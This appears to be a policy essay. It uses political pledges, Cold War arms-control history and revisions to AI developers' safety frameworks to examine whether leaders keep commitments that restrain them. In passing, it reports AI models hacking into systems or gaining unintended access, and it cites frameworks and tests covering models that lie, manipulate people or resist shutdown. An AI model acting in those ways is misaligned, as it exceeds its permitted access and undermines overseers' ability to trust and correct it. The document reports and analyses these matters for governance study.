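Parties that governed alone kept more pledges than parties in coalitions. After controlling for economic growth, time in office and other influences, Thomson and colleagues found that a party in a majority coalition had 66% lower odds of keeping a pledge than a party governing alone with a majority. If the party governing alone had an 80% chance of keeping a pledge, the coalition party would have a 58% chance. Parties that governed alone without a parliamentary majority were as likely to keep their pledges as those that had one.

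These results are good news for promises in general but less so for safety commitments. Most election pledges are promises to use power, for example by building houses or cutting a tax, and a party with more power can keep them more easily. Likewise, a developer that promised to spend more on safety research could do so more easily with a frontrunner's revenue. But a promise to delay a model or let outsiders block its release is a promise to leave power unused, and taking the lead does not make that easier unless the lead is long.

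About 9% of the governing parties' pledges were promises to leave something unchanged, such as a tax or benefit. Governments kept 89% of these, regardless of the type of government. Inertia helps here, because changing a law takes work. At an AI company, inertia works against a promise to hold back. Staff build and release models unless somebody stops them, so keeping the promise takes repeated effort.

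### Promises made from behind

Thomson and colleagues also compared parties by where they stood when they made their promises. Across all governments, parties that had never governed had 46% lower odds of keeping a promise than parties already in office. Among parties that went on to govern alone, the odds were 68% lower. If a party already in office had an 80% chance of keeping a promise, a newcomer governing alone would have a 56% chance. Opposition parties that had governed before fell in between, and the difference between them and incumbents could have been due to chance.

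Thomson and colleagues had expected this, because a party that doubts it will ever govern can promise things that would be hard to deliver. If they are right, such a party's promises were less realistic from the start, and winning need not have changed it. An underdog in AI that promises to pause for a year once it leads may be making the same kind of promise. If so, its failure to pause would be stronger evidence that the promise was unrealistic than that taking the lead had changed the underdog. Inexperience could also explain the difference between parties, since new ministers may be worse at getting laws passed. Among coalition parties alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

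Promises also fail because of circumstances. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026), a Cambridge University Press post about a book on globalisation and democracy, rejects the view that broken pledges come only from feckless or lying politicians. Its example is German leaders who announced rapid green transitions and then ran into constitutional limits on borrowing, rising energy prices and lobbying by industry. Parties of any rank would have met the same obstacles. Thomson and colleagues found that governments keep more pledges when the economy grows faster, which also suggests that keeping pledges depends more on means than on motives.

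Governments may keep the promises voters care about less often than promises in general. In *Which Promises Actually Matter*, Mellon and colleagues (2021) studied the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto. They used a survey experiment to estimate how central each promise was to the party's offer, then gave the more central promises more weight. According to PoliticsHome, the government kept 69% of its promises when each counted equally, but 48% when they were weighted by centrality. It kept four of the ten promises that the public considered most important.

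One government is a small sample, and this one had lost its majority and was trying to leave the European Union. But the result weakens the idea that public attention makes a promise more likely to be kept. The most visible promises are often the most ambitious, and a government can keep a long list of administrative promises while failing to keep the one that won it the election. Counting an AI company's commitments could mislead in the same way, because the company might keep nineteen promises to publish documents and break the only one that would have delayed a product.

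### Limits on the winner's own power

Thomson and colleagues do not report separately on pledges that would limit the government's own power, which are the closest political equivalent of an AI developer's promise to restrain itself. Evidence on these pledges has to come from voter surveys and individual cases.

Surveys suggest that voters are less attached to limits on power when their own side governs. Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022), in *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, found that Americans were more willing to support measures that weaken democratic norms when their own party held power. Christenson and Kriner (2017), in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?*, found that party loyalty and policy preferences shaped opinion about a president acting without Congress much more than constitutional principle did. But Reeves and Rogowski (2022), in *No Blank Check*, argue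 that most Americans are wary of presidents acting alone, including presidents they like, and that this wariness restrains presidents.

Both sides may be partly right, since people can dislike unchecked power in general and still make an exception for a measure they want. Whether a promise holds depends on whether they make that exception when a decision comes up. If a company's staff and admirers react as these voters do, the people who demanded outside checks on its rivals may be slow to demand the same checks on the company once it leads, because they trust it.

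Some parties have abandoned limits on their own power soon after winning. Before Canada's 2015 election, Justin Trudeau's Liberals were the third party in parliament, and they promised it would be the last election under first-past-the-post voting. That system then gave them 54% of the seats for about 40% of the vote. In February 2017 Trudeau dropped the promise, saying no consensus had formed on a replacement. The parties did disagree about a replacement, but the Liberals also had far more to lose from reform than when they promised it.

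A leader's view of the limits on their power can also shift. In 2007, as a candidate, Barack Obama told the *Boston Globe* that a president could not order an attack without Congress unless the country faced an actual or imminent threat. In 2011, as president, he ordered air strikes on Libya without a vote in Congress. His lawyers argued that the operation was too limited to count as a war in the constitutional sense. Obama made both the promise and the decision, so a change of leader cannot explain the difference. His administration concluded that the principle did not apply to Libya, without rejecting the principle itself. Similarly, the easiest way for a developer to avoid a burdensome safeguard is to conclude that the conditions requiring it have not been met.

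But winners sometimes limit their own power. Britain's Labour Party won a large majority in 1997 after eighteen years in opposition. It had promised Scotland and Wales a vote on having their own legislatures, and held both referendums within five months. It also passed a freedom of information law, which Tony Blair later said he regretted. Yet it never held the referendum it had promised on changing the voting system, which had just given it 63% of the seats for 43% of the vote. Many Labour members of parliament would have lost their seats if the system had changed.

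Britain held a referendum on its voting system in 2011, under a Conservative prime minister who opposed the change, because the Conservatives needed the Liberal Democrats to form a government and the Liberal Democrats insisted on the vote. This fits Thomson and colleagues' data. Sharing power made parties less likely to keep their pledges overall, but within coalitions, the odds of a party keeping a pledge nearly doubled when another governing party had made a similar one.

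When Republicans took control of the US House of Representatives in 1995 after forty years in the minority, they limited the Speaker, who leads the House, to eight years in the post and committee chairs to six. In 2003 they abolished the Speaker's limit but kept the one on chairs. Ordinary members who hoped to become chairs had a reason to defend the limit on chairs, but few members could expect to become Speaker.

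### A pattern to test on AI developers

These cases suggest that a frontrunner is most likely to keep a promise when doing so requires its new resources, or when somebody with influence over the frontrunner also wants the promise kept. It is more likely to break a promise that only limits what it can do with its lead, particularly if it decides for itself when the limit applies. A frontrunner that followed this pattern would keep publishing reports and paying for safety research while weakening its promises to delay releases or accept an outside veto. Labour's early referendums suggest an exception when a winner hands over power at once, before getting used to having it. Once Scotland had a parliament, the government could not have taken that power back without resistance.

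A specific promise makes it clear when a party has failed to keep it. A developer that has promised "appropriate" testing can test less and say that its judgement of what is appropriate has changed. If it has promised thirty days of testing by an outside laboratory, it has to break the promise or rewrite it in public to test less. Thomson and colleagues studied only testable pledges, so their data cannot show whether parties keep these more often than vague ones.

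Partners need enough leverage to refuse the frontrunner something it wants. A large customer that will not buy an untested model has that leverage, and so does a regulator that can withhold approval. An industry body that polices its own members may lack it if the frontrunner can leave or outvote the rest.

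## The record of states that gained a lead in dangerous technology

Voters can remove a government that breaks an election pledge, but a state that breaks a promise to other states seldom faces a court that can punish it. If the state is far enough ahead, no rival can punish it either. The closest precedents for AI commitments are states' promises about nuclear weapons, biological weapons and missile defence.

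### The American nuclear monopoly

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that a United Nations commission work out how to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals. The United States was the only country with such weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who headed a public power company, oversaw the report that turned this proposal into a plan in March 1946. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs, and would spread the plants among many countries. If a state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have time to respond before it could build a bomb. The report set out no punishments because it relied on this warning time.

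President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In June 1946 Baruch added automatic punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed banning the bomb and destroying all existing ones within three months, with controls to follow. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

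The United States kept building atomic bombs in the meantime. It tested two in the Pacific in July 1946, and its stockpile grew from about nine that year to about 170 in 1949.

Historians disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. The traditional view is that a generous proposal failed because Stalin would not admit inspectors. Revisionists reply that Baruch's terms would have preserved the American monopoly for as long as the United States wished, since it would have had a large say in when the controls were good enough. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. In *The Quest for Security* (1974), Barton Bernstein argued that neither government would take the risks the other needed it to take. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Stalin ordered an all-out atomic programme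 in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, which makes it doubtful that gentler terms would have succeeded.

Bernstein's reading fits the evidence best, and it doesn't require American values to have changed. On this reading, both sides faced the commitment problem. But the United States did not break a promise, because it had made disarmament depend on conditions that never arose. How long it expected its lead to last may also have affected how much it offered. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to catch up. If the American government had expected it to take four, it might have been more willing to compromise.

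The United States broke a lesser-known promise to Britain. In 1944 Roosevelt agreed with Churchill that their countries would keep collaborating fully on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. By then Roosevelt was dead and most members of Congress had never heard of the agreement, so a change in who made the decisions explains much of the breach.

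### China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first

China declared on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. It had tested one device, while the United States had about 29,000 warheads. China gave up very little by making this pledge, because a Chinese first strike would have been suicidal.

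China's nuclear forces have since become much stronger. The US Defense Department estimates that China's stockpile grew from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to the low 600s by the end of 2024, and expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030. China has also dug about 300 new silos for long-range missiles. It still trails the United States, which has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile. China maintains its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In 2024 it proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree on a similar pledge, and in November 2025 it repeated its own in a policy paper on arms control.

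Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), attribute China's long restraint largely to its leaders' beliefs. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping thought nuclear weapons were useful for little beyond deterring attack and resisting blackmail, so a small force was enough. Others think China was restrained because it was poor and technically backward, and that the pledge presented this weakness as a principle. The build-up does not fully settle which view is right, because a state that wants only to retaliate may still need more missiles if American missile defences and precision weapons improve.

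Outsiders also cannot check the pledge, since it would be tested only in a war, and its limits are unclear. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told reporters that China might respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional American attack on its territory. The government said he had given his personal view. The Defense Department believes that China is preparing to launch missiles on warning of an incoming attack. Such a launch would be consistent with the pledge only if the warning were correct.

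The Soviet Union made the same no-first-use pledge in 1982, when it had the largest army in Europe. Russia withdrew it in 1993, after that army had collapsed. NATO has never made such a pledge, because during the Cold War it expected to lose a conventional war in Europe. A state's willingness to promise no first use therefore seems to depend more on its conventional strength than on how its nuclear arsenal ranks against others. If so, China's stronger army and navy make its pledge easier to keep, even though its larger nuclear arsenal also makes first use more feasible.

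### Giving up biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had spent about 25 years developing biological weapons and had tested them in large trials over the Pacific. On 25 November President Nixon renounced them without asking for anything in return. He committed the country to destroying its stocks and doing only defensive research. Three months later he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

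The US armed forces destroyed their stocks of biological weapons by 1973. The Central Intelligence Agency did not fully comply. A Senate committee found in 1975 that the agency's staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. But the rest of the government had given up a working weapons programme while the country was strong, which makes this the clearest case of a leader restraining itself.

In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker gives several reasons for President Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. Military planners doubted that the weapons would be reliable in battle. Scientific advisers warned that they were cheap, so an American programme would show poorer states how to threaten the United States. Nixon also wanted to calm public anger over chemical warfare in Vietnam and over a 1968 accident that killed thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah. His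 speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

These reasons have more to do with incentives than conscience. Nixon renounced a weapon that the United States hardly needed and that could have helped weaker countries close the gap. A comparable step for an AI frontrunner would be giving up a capability that was dangerous and easy to copy but contributed little to its lead. Nixon's decision is weaker evidence about whether a frontrunner would give up what keeps it ahead.

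The leader's restraint did not spread to its main rival. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of that programme, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. The United States also helped keep inspections out of the treaty. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement to add them, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories.

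### Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly level in nuclear strength when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. Each promised not to defend its whole territory against missiles, so that neither could strike first and then block the retaliation. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, later reduced to one.

For years the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required the United States to give up almost nothing. Its only missile-defence site, in North Dakota, worked so poorly that Congress voted to close it within days of its becoming fully operational. The treaty came under strain from 1983, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still roughly level. That year President Reagan announced research on space-based defences, and two years later his administration reinterpreted the treaty to permit tests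 that earlier governments had thought it banned. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, built a large radar in Siberia that broke the treaty, as its foreign minister admitted in 1989.

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States far ahead of any other military power. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The treaty allowed this, and it ended in June 2002. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia then abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, and in 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences.

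Bush's officials said the United States was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because the threat had changed. North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, and a treaty with Russia did nothing to stop North Korea. Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay, in *America Unbound* (2003), instead stress Bush's belief that the country would be safer without the constraints that allies and institutions placed on it. A third explanation is that Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences on the United States for withdrawing.

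Soviet weakness alone does not seem to explain why the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because it stayed in for ten years after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty and put off deploying a missile defence that would have violated it. The Senate also wanted a national missile defence before Bush took office, and voted 97 to 3 in 1999 to deploy one as soon as the technology allowed. Most plausibly, the lead meant that leaving would have few consequences, better technology and a new threat made leaving attractive, and a new president decided when to do it.

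### What the United States accepts and refuses on AI

The United States was already ahead in AI in 2023 and has stayed ahead, but its commitments have changed considerably. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal that order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The change of president can explain this reversal, but taking the lead cannot, because American models were ahead both before and after it.

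Trump's main safety measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after his preferred term for AI. He signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it. The companies also agreed that their models should not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed such incidents.

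The accord creates no legal duties for the government to enforce and sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI, though its text leaves open that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

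At a Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision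 to use nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to approving a whole campaign.

A warning channel doesn't slow the leader down, because it needs only a small staff and reveals only what the sender chooses. Public statements in mid-November did not explain even basics such as who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could still matter a great deal in a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, when the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons, and they have kept it through every later dispute.

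The United States has refused measures that might reduce its lead. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reports. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation of AI in Shenzhen. The United States has also restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new curbs on those chips among the strains on the relationship after the summit. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the leaders did not resolve the dispute over the chips.

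Export controls can support a safety commitment or replace one. If they lengthen the United States' lead, they give it more time for safety work, but no American commitment obliges anyone to use the time that way. Amodei wants the country to keep the controls while it seeks coordination with China on safety.

### What China asks for and what it restricts

China asks for common rules on AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for international cooperation on AI risks, and in 2025 China proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai. EconoTimes reports that in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

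Some of what China asks for would also help it catch up. The 2023 initiative objected to technological monopolies and to unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains, which fairly describes how Beijing sees American chip controls. Like the Soviet Union when Gromyko made his proposal in 1946, a country that is behind can sincerely fear a technology and still prefer rules that would remove the leader's advantage.

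China also restricts other countries' access to its AI. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including speech recognition and personalised recommendations, to its list of restricted exports, which companies can export only with a government licence. President Trump was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok, which relies on personalised recommendations. In October 2026 China proposed further export controls on AI.

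China trails the United States in AI but leads nearly every other country, and its companies make the strongest open-weight models. It therefore has some of the same reasons to control exports to countries further behind that the United States has to control exports to China. Export controls are consistent with China's calls for cooperation, which never included a promise to share everything, but they suggest that its position on openness could change further if it took the lead.

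### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain has no leading AI company of its own. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American firm. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact".

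*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is used for good and kept from bad actors. Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, but none of the aims limits how fast companies may develop it.

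The compact would require little of Britain and would suit its strengths. Its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, and Burnham is offering the institute's expertise to companies and other governments. Persuading the United States would be harder, as its president rejected global regulation eleven days before Burnham set out these aims.

British policy has also changed, though Britain's rank has not. Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety in 2023. In February 2025, under a different prime minister, it joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on AI that China signed at a summit in Paris. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and security.

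### Whether those behind ask for rules and those ahead resist them

This claim fits current positions on AI well, but it fits the historical record much less well. The United States leads in AI and refuses global rules, while China and Britain ask for them.

| Proposed rule | Ahead at the time | Main supporters | Main opponents | Fits the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International ownership of atomic plants, 1946 | United States | United States | Soviet Union | No |
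| Immediate ban on atomic bombs, 1946 | United States | Soviet Union | United States | Yes |
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | United States, then Soviet Union | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | China, France | No |
| Limits on missile defence, 1967 | United States | United States | Soviet Union, at first | No |
| Keeping those limits, 2001 | United States | Russia | United States | Yes |
| Global rules on AI, 2026 | United States | China, Britain | United States | Yes |

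The strongest case against the claim is the origin of the missile-defence treaty. In 1967 the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles and asked the Soviet Union to limit defences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defensive weapons were moral and offensive ones were not. The two countries agreed to limits in 1972, and three decades later it was Russia that defended them. The test ban is nearly as strong a counterexample. In 1963 China called it a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear powers' monopoly, and it exploded its own first bomb the next year. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons also counts against the claim, because the stronger state gave up the weapons before any treaty required it to.

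AI has an exception of its own in Anthropic, which leads the field narrowly but is asking for rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would include compulsory testing and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The federal government has declined such rules, though several American states have passed their own. A rule that binds every American developer would also protect Anthropic from being overtaken while it slowed down, so its interests and principles may coincide.

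A better generalisation is that states favour rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Leaders like rules that stop others from catching up, such as test bans, and followers like rules that take away the leader's advantage. This explains every row of the table, and perhaps 1969 as well, because cheap biological weapons would have helped the weak. But one can nearly always find some way that a rule a state supported would have hurt its rivals more, so to test the idea fairly, one would have to work out who stands to lose from a rule before seeing who supports it. For example, a ban on publishing the parameters of the most dangerous models would probably burden Chinese developers more than American ones, so the United States should be more willing to accept that ban than a limit on speed, and China less willing.

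### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The four main cases are too few to show how often states keep such commitments after taking the lead. The United States ended one commitment after it had pulled ahead, kept a second with a small exception, and never reached the point of fulfilling a third. China has so far kept its own. Even if the four cases were a random sample with clear outcomes, and the state had kept its word in two of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 7% to 93%.

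The best-known cases of states that led in dangerous technology are far from a random sample. People remember them because they were dramatic, and a broken treaty is more dramatic than one that officials quietly observe for fifty years. Suppose leading states had made 100 promises about dangerous technology and kept 80. If historians wrote about half of the broken promises but only one in twenty of the kept ones, readers would know of ten broken promises and four kept ones, and the rate of keeping promises would look like 29% instead of 80%. Famous cases can also make states look more reliable than they were. The Biological Weapons Convention was celebrated for years before outsiders learned how thoroughly the Soviet Union had violated it.

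Three of the four cases also concern the United States, and all four arose from the Cold War, so a single feature of American politics or of that rivalry could have shaped several of them. The promises differ as well. Baruch offered to disarm on conditions, Nixon acted alone, the missile-defence treaty had an exit clause, and China's pledge would be tested only in a war. Estimating how often states keep such promises would require a complete list of similar ones, including the unremarkable ones, with each state's position when it made the promise and when the promise became hard to keep.

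## How AI developers' written commitments changed as their positions changed

An AI developer can rewrite its own safety policy whenever its leadership agrees, whereas a state that leaves a treaty usually has to give notice and will face objections from other governments. Comparing versions of each company's policy shows when the company loosened a promise, where it stood relative to its competitors at the time, and what reason it gave.

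### OpenAI's promises from behind and from in front

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when most researchers thought Google and its subsidiary DeepMind were ahead. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. It suggested a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

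In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. The promise requires nothing of OpenAI while it leads, as it did for most of the year after GPT-4 came out. Anthropic's narrow lead in late 2026 is closer to the case the Charter describes, and OpenAI has kept competing. This doesn't necessarily break the promise, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to AGI, and neither question can be settled by benchmark scores.

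In July 2023, four months after GPT-4 put it in the lead, OpenAI made a promise better suited to a leading developer. It set up a team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". The pledge was unusual in giving a number, but the amount did not grow with OpenAI's later computing power. If that power tripled every year, for example, a fifth of the 2023 total would be about 2% of the company's total two years later. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 without changing any policy document, so comparing policy texts would miss this case.

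### Limits on military use

Google made its best-known promise while it was ahead in AI. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". By Epoch AI's measure, OpenAI led that day, and Google did not pass it until seven weeks later. Google had made the promise while it was ahead, so dropping it while behind is the opposite of what one would expect if taking the lead weakened promises.

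Two other developers had already loosened similar limits. In January 2024 OpenAI, then still the frontrunner, removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but still forbade using its models to develop weapons. It said it wanted clearer rules and room for national-security projects. In November 2024 Meta, which was behind, opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, although its standard terms prohibited military use. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued this would help the United States stay ahead of China.

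Three companies in different positions changed their commitments in the same direction within thirteen months. A shared cause, such as the Pentagon's growing demand for AI or alarm about China, explains this better than their rank does.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

On the day it dropped the weapons pledge, Google published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm and the safeguards for each. Google wrote that some safeguards do little for society unless every developer uses them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

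OpenAI added a comparable clause ten weeks later. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In the April 2025 version, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken the top place from OpenAI three weeks earlier. The timing may be a coincidence, since a policy of that length takes months to write.

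Neither company simply weakened its commitments. OpenAI's four conditions would make a quiet weakening hard to defend. Google's third version, published in September 2025, was stricter in several ways. It added risks from models that manipulate people or resist being shut down, and extended safety reviews to some models that Google uses only internally. But both companies had told their rivals that a careless competitor could lower the standard for everyone, a year before Anthropic made its own larger change.

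Developers further behind have mostly promised less. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has led some indexes briefly at most. In February 2025 it published a draft framework that covered only future models. It promised a full version within three months but took six. One target in the full version was for a model to lie in fewer than half the cases of a test that pressures it to be dishonest. A developer with such undemanding commitments has little to withdraw later, so its record will look stable even if its rank changes.

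Meta retreated from a larger promise without ever having taken the lead. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, committed the company to releasing its models openly, partly because he thought open models would be safer. A year later, with Meta further behind, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Safety may have been the real reason, but a company that hopes to catch up also has a commercial reason to stop giving away its best work.

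### How Anthropic's promise to pause disappeared

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when it was well behind OpenAI. The policy used "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. According to Williams and Freund, its central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

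Even in the first version, Anthropic allowed that it might loosen the rules because of a rival, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, broadened the exception. If any developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

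Anthropic also weakened or dropped smaller commitments. The 2024 version of its policy let it run its full tests every six months instead of every three. Anthropic said the shorter interval had encouraged rushed work, and disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, a requirement it now considered needlessly complex. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the level designed for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer required Anthropic to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later Anthropic released its first model under that standard.

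OpenAI or Google was ahead on each of those dates. By February 2026 Anthropic was close to the front, and it rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the promise to pause with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse and recording all its important development work so that AI can search the records for threats. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, including much stronger security against theft by governments. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

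Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. The first was that tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But even a large laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high, and stronger models were available by the time such trials finished. The second reason was that governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. The third was that nobody could meet the highest standards alone. RAND, an American research institute, had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

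Anthropic gives a fourth reason, competition, in the policy itself. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because of harm it expected from keeping it, rather than harm that had already occurred.

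### The "Anthropic in the lead" clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps part of the old promise in an appendix on competitors. This version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under the heading "Anthropic in the lead", the company promises to delay both development and deployment if two conditions are met.

The first condition is that Anthropic has developed, or "will imminently develop", a highly capable model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to bring further acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal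 progress in one. If models normally became nine times better each year, counting both computing power and more efficient methods, at the doubled pace they would become 81 times better (9 × 9).

Anthropic revised this definition twice in five months. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that AI progress itself had to double, which is harder than doubling each researcher's output. In July it addressed the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but something else slows it down. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress and AI tools brought it back to normal, the threshold would not be crossed under the July wording, even though the tools had doubled the rate. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady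 progress does not qualify. The argument is reasonable, but the change also makes the condition harder to meet.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether the clause's first condition was met. That condition concerns a model that exists or is imminent, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or when it expected them.

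The second condition is that Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The policy does not define "soon" or "clear evidence", and it does not list the competitors.

If both conditions hold, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. Under those recommendations, the developer of a model that automates AI research would have to show that even teams backed by powerful states could not misuse or steal the model, that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody had trained it, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. Anthropic would delay until it could make that case, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

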